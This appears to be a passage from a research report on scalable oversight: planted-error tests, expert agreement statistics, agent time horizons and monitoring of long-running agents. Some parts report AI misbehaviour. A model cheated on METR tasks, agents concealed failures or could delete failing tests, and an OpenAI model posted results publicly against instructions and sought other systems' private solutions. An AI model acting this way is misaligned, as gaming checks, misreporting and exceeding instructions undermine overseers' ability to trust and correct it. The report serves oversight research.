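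*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified experiment at Anthropic that used existing answer keys in place of live experts. Four people per task answered multiple-choice questions, first in conversation with a model and then alone. One task used specialist exam questions, and the other used questions about long stories, with a five-minute limit.

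| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. However, Bowman and colleagues hired five people per task and excluded the best performer from each group, who had outperformed the model unaided and so did not count as a non-expert. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which is impossible for work that nobody can check.

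When the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions. This may be the most useful result for a developer, because reviewers' certainty would have been a poor guide to whether they had reached their failure point.

McAleese and colleagues tried a related design on hard competition programming problems, using automatic tests to determine which solutions were correct. Contractors saw two solutions written by a model, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and an AI critic did not significantly improve it. This comes close to the curve that an advance statement needs, which plots reviewers' accuracy against difficulty for errors that nobody planted.

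All these designs stop working once no expert or automatic test can supply the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest also taking answers from research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. Reviewers could judge a model's attempt at such a problem, and the developer could compare their verdicts with what researchers found.

### Testing reviewers who have AI assistance

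If reviewers use AI assistance in their normal work, they should have it in the test too. But the developer should also test them without it, because assistance can hide a decline in the reviewers' own ability.

Early results were encouraging. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to write summaries containing a deliberate flaw that would be hard to detect. Other people then looked for problems, with no time limit. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time when they also saw eight criticisms written by a model, but they still missed more than half of the flaws with this help. The summaries' writers considered 73% of the criticisms valid when reviewers worked unaided and 71% when they had help, so the reviewers had not just accepted whatever the model wrote.

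Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can explain every flaw it can recognise. They had the model write two answers and compared two methods of choosing between them. The first used the model's own estimate of which answer was more likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticised each answer and people judged how serious the criticisms were. If the first method picks better answers, the model is recognising flaws that it doesn't explain. The first method did pick better summaries, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. For addition and a reading test, the second method did better. These models are now very old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The measurement is still useful because reviewers may take an assistant's failure to mention a problem as a sign that there isn't one.

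Shi and colleagues found a more serious problem in their 2026 experiment, the one where choosing from a model's short list made people worse at correcting its mistakes. In a second kind of assistance they tested, the model split a question into parts, answered the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose by two percentage points, but accuracy on the questions the model got wrong by itself fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A developer that recorded only the overall figure would have concluded that the assistance worked.

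The pattern was the same for dangerous plans written for AI agents. Unaided committees misjudged 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 18.8% for committees using the short list and 15.1% for committees using the divided questions. Both assisted groups did better than unaided committees on safe plans. If the limit for misjudged unsafe plans had been 10%, unaided committees would have narrowly exceeded it and assisted committees would have clearly exceeded it.

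This may be partly because people had little left to contribute. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts. When the top-ranked answer on the short list was wrong but the right one was also listed, people choosing from it picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another, even though they could not see the ranking.

Shi and colleagues' comparison does not prove that the assistance caused these changes, and the effects varied widely between tasks. On questions about bias, both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points. A developer can deal with this variation by first running the assistant on the planted flaws, then reporting reviewers' misses separately for the flaws it caught and the flaws it missed. Reviewers' results on the flaws the assistant missed show how much protection they add.

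### Blind tests for safety researchers

The most important judgements in a safety plan come from researchers who decide whether evidence about a model is sound. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about having AI systems do safety research, describes a proposal to test AI safety researchers by giving them faulty research outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them about the fault. If they missed fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to find complex ones.

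The post's author now thinks that the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that something similar might. The author gives only "various reasons", but some difficulties are clear. There are few suitable researchers, and a test with 59 flawed papers would take a lot of their time. Research is also a fuzzy task, so a researcher who approves a flawed paper may reasonably argue that the flaw doesn't matter, whereas a planted bug either breaks the program or doesn't. If the planted flaws are simple enough to avoid such arguments, a good result is little evidence that reviewers would catch harder ones.

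The post calls a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues the closest attempt so far. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, which shows that skilled people with suitable tools can find a planted fault in a model. But the teams knew they were conducting an audit, and they were examining the model itself rather than judging whether a piece of research was correct.

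Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise closer to the original idea. One team would instruct an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI assistance. The researchers would record which kinds of error escaped and how serious they were. This doesn't require a precise miss rate, so the exercise could be useful with far fewer researchers.

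### Flaws that training leaves behind

The main weakness of planted-error tests is that people plant the mistakes they can imagine, while training on human approval leaves the mistakes that people don't notice. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers accepted many more of the model's wrong programs after RLHF than before. They would probably have scored about the same both times on a fixed set of planted bugs, because RLHF changed the programs and not the reviewers.

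A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of a model's flaws are of a kind that reviewers miss 5% of the time, and half are of a kind that they miss 40% of the time. A test with the same mixture gives an average miss rate of 22.5%. Now suppose training removes every flaw that reviewers catch and leaves the rest. About 89% of the surviving flaws are of the harder kind, and reviewers will miss 36% of flaws drawn from the new mixture. In general, if the average miss rate across kinds of flaw is $\bar{m}$ and its variance is $\operatorname{Var}(m)$, one such round of training raises the average to

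$$\bar{m} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(m)}{\bar{m}}.$$

Real training is messier than this and can create new flaws as well as remove old ones. But the formula gives developers a reason to publish a separate miss rate for each kind of flaw. If reviewers miss every kind equally often, the variance is zero and selection does no harm. If the rates vary widely, a low average miss rate offers little reassurance about the model after more training. The formula leaves out kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

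Training on planted errors can make this blind spot worse. McAleese and colleagues observed that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Human reviewers trained on planted flaws might likewise score better on the test while paying less attention to other flaws.

A planted-error test does not necessarily make reviewers look better than they are. In the CriticGPT study, the planted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than a set of naturally occurring bugs. But that second set contained only bugs that a rater had already noticed, so nobody knows how the planted bugs compared with natural ones that every rater had missed. A poor score on simple planted flaws is therefore strong evidence that reviewers are failing, while a good score is much weaker evidence that they are reliable.

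McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant errors that look more like the ones models really make. Zubeldia and colleagues have already used AI models to insert errors, and checked each edit automatically. Using models could help test reviewers on mistakes that no human colleague would make, but a model told to write an error may still not produce the ones it makes by accident.

A developer could also collect real errors that its reviewers missed and someone found later. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, they showed its criticism to contractors, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second contractor who saw no criticism gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is uneven because the first group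 contained only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Still, it suggests that a second human opinion would catch few of these errors. The developer could mix the collected errors into later tests to see how reviewers handle flaws that have already passed human review, though the collection would miss errors that neither an AI critic nor later use exposes.

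## Reading disagreement among experts

When nobody can confidently grade a model's outputs, a developer can still have two experts judge each output independently and record how often they disagree. If every output is either acceptable or not, exactly one expert is wrong each time they disagree, so experts who disagree on 26% of outputs have an average error rate of at least 13%. The disagreement rate doesn't show how much higher their error rate could be, because both experts can also be wrong about the same output.

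### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of outputs on which two experts give the same verdict. It is flattering when most outputs get the same verdict anyway. Suppose two experts each accept 80 of 100 outputs and agree on 74. If each had accepted 80% at random, they would still have agreed on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

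$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.74 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.19.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) sets out a widely used scale on which values up to 0.20 count as "none to slight" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial".

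The counts behind the 74% explain the low score. Both experts accept 67 outputs, both reject 7, and they split on 26. When one expert rejects an output, the other accepts it 13 times out of 20.

Agreement can look even higher in panels of three than in pairs. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works for any number of raters, was only 0.34. The researchers thought alpha missed the broader pattern, but two of three people can easily agree by chance. If all three guessed, at least two would match 62.5% of the time on questions with four options and every time on questions with two.

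Kappa becomes unstable when nearly all verdicts are the same. For *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), annotators checked where AI agents' reproductions of social-science results differed from the originals. They agreed on the type of difference 96% of the time, but kappa was zero. Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1. *AnyGroundBench* (2026) uses it for quality checks in which most verdicts were "acceptable". With two possible verdicts, AC1 takes chance agreement to be $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share accepted. For the invented experts, chance agreement is 32% and AC1 is 0.62, which counts as substantial agreement, although the same 100 pairs of verdicts count as only slight agreement on kappa.

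When rejections are rare and important, AC1 can be the more misleading of the two. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 882 papers to two independent committees without telling the committees (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and reviewers on the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. The measures below are calculated from those counts.

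| Measure | Invented experts | NeurIPS ethics flags |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 74% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| When one side rejects or flags, the other does too | 35% | 13% |

The committees agreed on 96% of papers because they flagged very few, but the papers they flagged were mostly different. A developer looking for rare dangerous outputs has the same problem. It should publish the raw counts and focus mainly on the last row, which could be called the rejection overlap.

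### Why experts disagree

Experts already disagreed a great deal when humans wrote all the work they reviewed. In 2021, NeurIPS committees disagreed on whether to accept 23.0% of papers, compared with the 35.1% expected by chance (a kappa of about 0.34). One committee rejected roughly half the papers that the other accepted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes a 2014 experiment that sent about 10% of 1,678 submissions to two committees and produced similar results. A high level of disagreement therefore doesn't by itself show that AI's work has exceeded reviewers' ability to judge it. That depends on which of at least four possible causes produced the disagreement.

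Unclear criteria are the easiest source of disagreement to fix. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three trained graders wrote their own marking schemes for business cases, and on one case their scores ranged from 0% to 100%. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether chatbot responses met set criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The rate was 28.0% where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4% where the medical question itself was unsettled, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Uncertainty about medicine therefore added almost nothing, perhaps because physicians can agree on how a response should handle an open question even if none of them knows the answer. These categories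 explain only about 3% of the variation, though, and most of the disagreement is specific to individual cases.

Experts can also understand an output equally well but disagree about its value. When the NeurIPS organisers asked senior reviewers about the papers that had divided the committees, 48% of responses called the paper borderline and 45% stood by their own committee's decision. Some disputes were about how much a contribution was worth or how serious its limitations were. Two reviewers of an AI agent's plan might agree on what it would do but disagree on whether the risk is acceptable. Better reviewers would not settle that disagreement, so the developer has to decide what standard it wants.

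Uneven expertise shows up in GPQA, a set of 448 four-option science questions that Rein and colleagues published with expert validation. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% after more than 30 minutes each with web access; guessing would have given 25%. LabIndex, an online catalogue of benchmarks, gives 74% for the experts after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Even after that adjustment, experts differed from the answer key on about a quarter of answers, and the figures alone don't show which was right.

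These results are old. As of September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists a top score of 95.45% on the test's best-known subset, and the company has stopped running it on new models. That subset kept only questions that both expert validators had answered correctly, so it can't measure how well experts judge questions they disagree on.

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, had uneven expertise. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers incorrect or misleading based on published literature. The audit used human reviewers and AI analysis. The original reviewers had spent only minutes on each question and did not have to verify the full solution.

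*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the benchmark's developers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives lower estimates of expert disagreement, at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert counts as disagreement, so much of the dispute depends on the counting rule. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer but that the others had missed. A vote can't show whether a lone dissenter is the only person who knows the crucial fact or the only one who doesn't, but asking for evidence can.

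The remaining cause is that experts really can't tell whether the output is sound, and only this one marks a failure point. It is easy to confuse with a harmless inability to choose between two good outputs. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark shows the difficulty. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked experienced professionals to compare unlabelled work by people and by models, which took over an hour per comparison. They scored each verdict $H$ as 1 for the model's work, 0 for the person's and 0.5 for a tie, and measured agreement between two graders as

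$$\mathbb{E}\big[1 - |H_1 - H_2|\big].$$

Agreement averaged 70.8% and was highest for the less capable models, whose work graders could more easily distinguish from a professional's. Chance agreement accounts for some of this difference. Two graders who each prefer the human's work 90% of the time will agree on 82% of comparisons by chance, but on only 50% if each prefers it half the time. Agreement can therefore fall as a model catches up with professionals, even if the graders are as good as ever at spotting errors.

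*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a study of AI-written plans for lung cancer research, had the same problem in a more severe form. The intraclass correlation for experts' ratings of overall quality was negative, which means that two ratings of the same output were no more alike than ratings of different outputs. Experts' ratings of the same output also differed by more than the ratings of the two kinds of agent being compared. The researchers suggest that the cause could be a poor rating scale, too little training for raters, real ambiguity, or outputs of very similar quality. These ratings can't support a decision about the agents, and they aren't enough to conclude that the experts had reached their failure point.

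### Separating the causes

A developer can begin by giving experts some of the same outputs again a few weeks later, without telling them. Suppose an expert's two verdicts on the same output differ a share $w$ of the time, and two experts differ from each other a share $D$ of the time. If random slips are equally likely on every output, the share of outputs on which the experts hold different settled views is

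$$d = \frac{D - w}{1 - 2w}.$$

If experts disagree with each other 26% of the time ($D$) and with their own earlier judgments 10% of the time ($w$), the stable disagreement between them ($d$) is 20%. Most of their disagreement is therefore stable, and it probably comes from differences in criteria, values or knowledge. If $w$ is also 26%, $d$ is zero. The experts then disagree with each other no more than they disagree with themselves, because they are either careless or unable to judge the outputs.

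No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody has measured how often physicians agree with their own earlier grades. Borgohain and Mariathas call this measurement the most important next step. They cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who looked again at slides showing atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

The developer can help resolve the remaining disagreement by giving the experts more time and any missing context, and then asking them to exchange reasons.

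| What happens | Likely cause | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts converge after the developer adds context or rewrites the criterion | Unclear criteria | Correct the instructions |
| Experts agree on the facts but still give different verdicts | Different values | Set the standard itself |
| One expert produces evidence that the others accept | Uneven expertise | Assign that kind of expert |
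| Experts contradict their earlier verdicts, and neither time nor discussion produces decisive evidence | Inability to tell | Treat it as a possible failure point |

If experts come closer to agreement only when they have twice as much time, the developer has to give them that much time routinely. Otherwise, human evaluation has failed under the conditions in which the developer uses it.

Experts should also be able to answer "I can't tell". In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, two annotators agreed on the source of an error only 48% of the time, largely because one chose "unsure" more often. Forcing them to answer yes or no would have hidden this difference. A rising share of "can't tell" answers is more direct evidence that human evaluation is failing than any agreement statistic, as long as reviewers don't lose pay or standing for saying so.

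Experts who discuss an output can talk each other into agreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues found 24 papers on which two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Anyone who saw only one committee would have thought the decision was clear. A developer should therefore record each expert's verdict before discussion starts and, for important decisions, have two groups discuss the output separately.

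### When experts agree and are wrong

Experts who miss the same flaws agree with each other about them, so disagreement can fall as reviewers get worse. Suppose 20% of outputs are flawed, two experts accept every sound output, and each catches a given flaw with probability $c$, independently of the other. They disagree on a share $0.2 \times 2c(1-c)$ of outputs. That is 3.6% when each catches 90% of flaws, 10% when each catches half, and 3.6% again when each catches only 10%. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 10%, a developer that tracked only disagreement would see it rise and then return to its original level, as if the problem had gone away.

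The rejection overlap does better here. In this simple model it equals $c$, so it falls steadily from 90% to 10%. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population, by trapping animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch both times.

But using the overlap to estimate how many flaws experts catch also assumes that their errors are independent. If experts catch half the kinds of flaw 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, they catch 50% of flaws overall, but their rejections overlap by 82%. The overlap is best treated as an optimistic estimate.

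Reviewers who agree can also share weaknesses, as a comparison of AI and human reviewers illustrates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The overlap between criticisms was 21.0% for pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. When they were correct, the AI reviewers' criticisms were more often significant and well supported than the humans'. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper and had 16 recurring weaknesses that the humans did not share, such as a poor grasp of a subfield's methods.

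A large panel doesn't correct for a taste that most of its experts share. For *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 experts compared research ideas written by AI models, and dropping half the experts at random barely changed the ranking of the models (the average rank correlation was 0.980). This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on which experts happened to vote, but it would be just as stable if it reflected a shared taste.

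Disagreement is still worth following up. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 medical claims that an AI verifier had accepted. They found errors in 3 of the 11 claims that a second AI judge disputed (27.3%) and 2 of the other 89 (2.2%). With so few errors, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The researchers also estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, which implies that about two-thirds of the wrong claims were outside the disputed group. Checking disputed outputs first uses experts' time efficiently, but if human reviewers followed the same pattern, checking only those outputs would miss most of the errors.

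### Work that crosses fields

Judging some outputs takes more kinds of knowledge than any one expert has. Specialists might disagree about such an output because each can judge only part of it, and finding a better specialist won't help. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose asking each specialist an easier question. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the illness isn't a heart disease.

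The method works on questions with $K$ possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, the developer asks a randomly chosen specialist whether the correct answer lies in their field. A "yes" supplies the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option. The developer then calculates $q$, the share of questions with a "no" on which the model avoided the ruled-out option.

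A correct answer always avoids that option. A wrong answer hits it with probability $1/(K-1)$, because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. If $A$ is the model's true accuracy, then

$$q = A + (1-A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an accuracy of 70%, and evaluators can calculate this without knowing the correct answer to any of the questions.

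Matching the precision of $n$ ordinary answers takes $\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right)n$ of these partial judgements, which is nearly four times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy. The formula also magnifies specialists' mistakes, because it multiplies any error in $q$ by $K-1$. With 16 options, an error of one percentage point in $q$ moves the estimated accuracy by 15 points.

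On a set of medical abstracts, the partial judgements gave an accuracy of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary answers. But Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' verdicts from known answers, so the experiment confirms that the arithmetic works and does not show whether real specialists can reliably rule out options on problems nobody can solve.

The method also estimates a model's accuracy across many questions, and it can't certify any single output. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit open-ended problems that are hard to divide into options. They suggest it could help with debugging, where engineers responsible for different components each confirm that a fault isn't in theirs. But a fault in how two components interact might be no engineer's responsibility. This problem is serious in a safety assessment, where specialists could each approve their own piece of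 evidence without anyone checking that the pieces fit together.

### When to run a planted-error test

A developer could have two experts independently grade one output in ten and record the rejection overlap for each kind of task. It should mix in some older-model outputs that these experts haven't seen. If the overlap falls on those too, the cause is probably a change in the reviewers or the criteria rather than the new model.

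The developer should run a planted-error test if the overlap falls on the new model's outputs but not on the old ones, and stays low after the developer has clarified the criteria and assigned suitable experts. The fall must be larger than chance would explain. With 100 rejected outputs in each sample, a drop from 60% to 45% is just large enough at the 95% level. The test would help show whether reviewers have stopped noticing flaws or the new model's work has only become more borderline.

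A sudden rise in agreement should prompt the same test. If disagreement falls while approval rises, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to produce flaws that no reviewer notices. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, approval rose but correctness hardly changed. The verdicts alone look the same in both cases. The developer also needs to run planted-error tests on a regular schedule, because errors that all its reviewers have always missed would not change the level of disagreement.

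## Checking long-running agent work

Planted-error tests and second opinions require somebody to read the whole output. This is often impractical with AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves, such as reading files, running programs and changing code. The finished product may be short, but it depends on hundreds of decisions. A reviewer who could judge any one of them correctly may still be unable to check the whole job.

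### Why length alone can defeat a reviewer

Suppose 1% of an agent's decisions are flawed and reviewers catch 80% of the flaws. Each decision then has a 0.2% chance of containing a flaw that gets through. If flaws occur independently, the chance that a task of $n$ decisions contains at least one undetected flaw is

$$1 - \big(1 - q(1-c)\big)^n,$$

where $q$ is the share of decisions that are flawed and $c$ is the share of flaws that reviewers catch. The result is about 10% for a task of 50 decisions and 63% for a task of 500, although the agent and the reviewers are equally good in both cases. To bring the longer task back to 10%, reviewers would have to catch 98% of flaws, or the agent's flaw rate would have to fall to 0.1%.

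Even this estimate is optimistic, because it is based on reviewers having ten times as long to check the longer task. If they have time for only 50 of the 500 decisions, they catch 8% of the flaws, and the chance that at least one goes undetected is 99.0%, compared with 99.3% without any review. In practice, many flaws are harmless, and flaws tend to cluster because an agent that misreads its instructions at the start may repeat the mistake throughout. With clustering, more tasks are free of flaws, but the rest contain more flaws each.

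Reviewers also miss much of what happens while an agent works. If an agent deletes a test that its code kept failing, the finished code passes every remaining test. The deletion appears in the agent's log, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that such records are long, dense and spread across components that can change or disappear. Agents produce them faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

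Better agents do not fully solve the problem, because people check less carefully when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research showing that reviewers miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. Suppose the agent's flaw rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but reviewers relax and catch 40% of flaws instead of 80%. The chance of at least one undetected flaw in 500 decisions then falls from 63% to 26%, but the developer would expect 10% if it assumed that reviewers still caught 80%.

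### How long a task agents can complete

The usual measure of task length is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and takes a geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

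$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because the probability of success is one half when $t = h$. The 80% horizon is $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of $h$ if $\beta = 1$. These horizons are measured in human time, not the time an agent spends working, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

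GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

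These numbers are much less exact than they look. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then had, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR has since added longer tasks. The numbers also depend on the curve chosen. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

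The human times are uncertain as well, since METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. A tenfold rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A developer that names a failure point in hours should say which tasks and which curve it used. Otherwise, a later change of method could move the failure point even if the model and the reviewers stayed the same.

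METR also chose tasks with clear success criteria that a program can check. The horizon therefore indicates how much work of this kind an agent can deliver, but it doesn't measure how much of that work a person could verify.

### Automatic tests as a substitute for careful review

Developers don't have time to read everything an agent produces, so they may rely on automatic tests instead of careful review. METR compared the two in *Research Update* (2025), using 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. METR gave the tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored its code with tests that the maintainers had written and the agent could not see. Its code passed 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

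METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged none of them ready to merge into the project. Four had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not correctly implement the main function. Except for errors in the main function, these problems were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed. The researchers estimated that the passing submissions would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the tasks from scratch.

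Four submissions are too few to estimate how often code passes tests without being ready to merge. Even if half of all passing code were ready, METR would have found none among four submissions about 6% of the time. The reviewers also compared the agent's code with the maintainers' version, and they did not work on the projects. METR's later study, in which maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes, was much stronger on both points.

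The two results suggest that automatic tests are useful for finding code that doesn't work, but that passing them is poor evidence that code meets standards the tests don't cover. A developer can still rely on these tests if it regularly gives careful reviewers a random sample of passing work and publishes how often the reviewers disagree with the tests. It should repeat this as tasks get longer, because the tasks in METR's 2025 comparison took people four hours at most.

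The models in both studies are now old, but similar gaps remain on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on the extrapolation and on what each company counts as a task, but a gap this large is a good reason for a developer to measure horizons on its own work, with people judging the results.

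### When agents overstate what they have finished

A reviewer with little time may read only the agent's closing report, so a false claim of completion does more harm on a long task than on a short one. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures. METR met a related problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. An evaluator who took the apparent successes at face value would have arrived at the highest figure, which is more than 20 times the lowest.

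Researchers disagree about how deliberate such behaviour is. In the first half of 2026, some who followed it closely thought that models generally admitted mistakes when asked directly, but were less sure whether models sometimes hid them on purpose. This suggests that asking the agent which parts it did not finish or could not verify is an easy precaution. The answers may not stay honest, though, because training that rewards apparent success could also reward more convincing denials.

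A developer can measure the problem by giving its agents impossible tasks, such as analysing a file that doesn't exist, and counting how often they report success. Nobody has to review the work, because every claim of completion is false. The developer can then estimate how far to trust completion reports on ordinary tasks. By definition, an agent fails half of the tasks at its 50% time horizon. Suppose it reports all of its successes and 30% of its failures as finished. Out of 100 such tasks, it reports 65 as finished, and 15 of those reports (23%) are false. Out of 100 tasks at its 80% horizon, it reports 86 as finished, and 6 of those reports (7%) are false. So the agent's reports become less trustworthy when the developer gives it harder tasks, even if it is no less honest.

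### Failures that OpenAI's tests missed

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed its own staff limited, monitored use of the model, and they observed unwanted behaviour that pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, because the benchmark's instructions called for submissions there. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately.

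OpenAI attributes the gap partly to its tests, which it had designed for models that work for shorter periods. Over a long run, each action can look acceptable by itself while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A human reviewer who judges actions one at a time could miss the same failures, even if every individual judgment is correct.

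OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. But it already knew about these situations, so the replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI also did not publish a catch rate, and it acknowledges that the model doesn't always misbehave again in a replay. By the time of the report, the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is more relevant evidence, although it depends on the monitor and the staff being able to recognise one.

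When the monitor raises an alarm and the work pauses, the user still has to decide whether the alarm was false and the work can continue. This may mean understanding hours or days of activity from a short inspection.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

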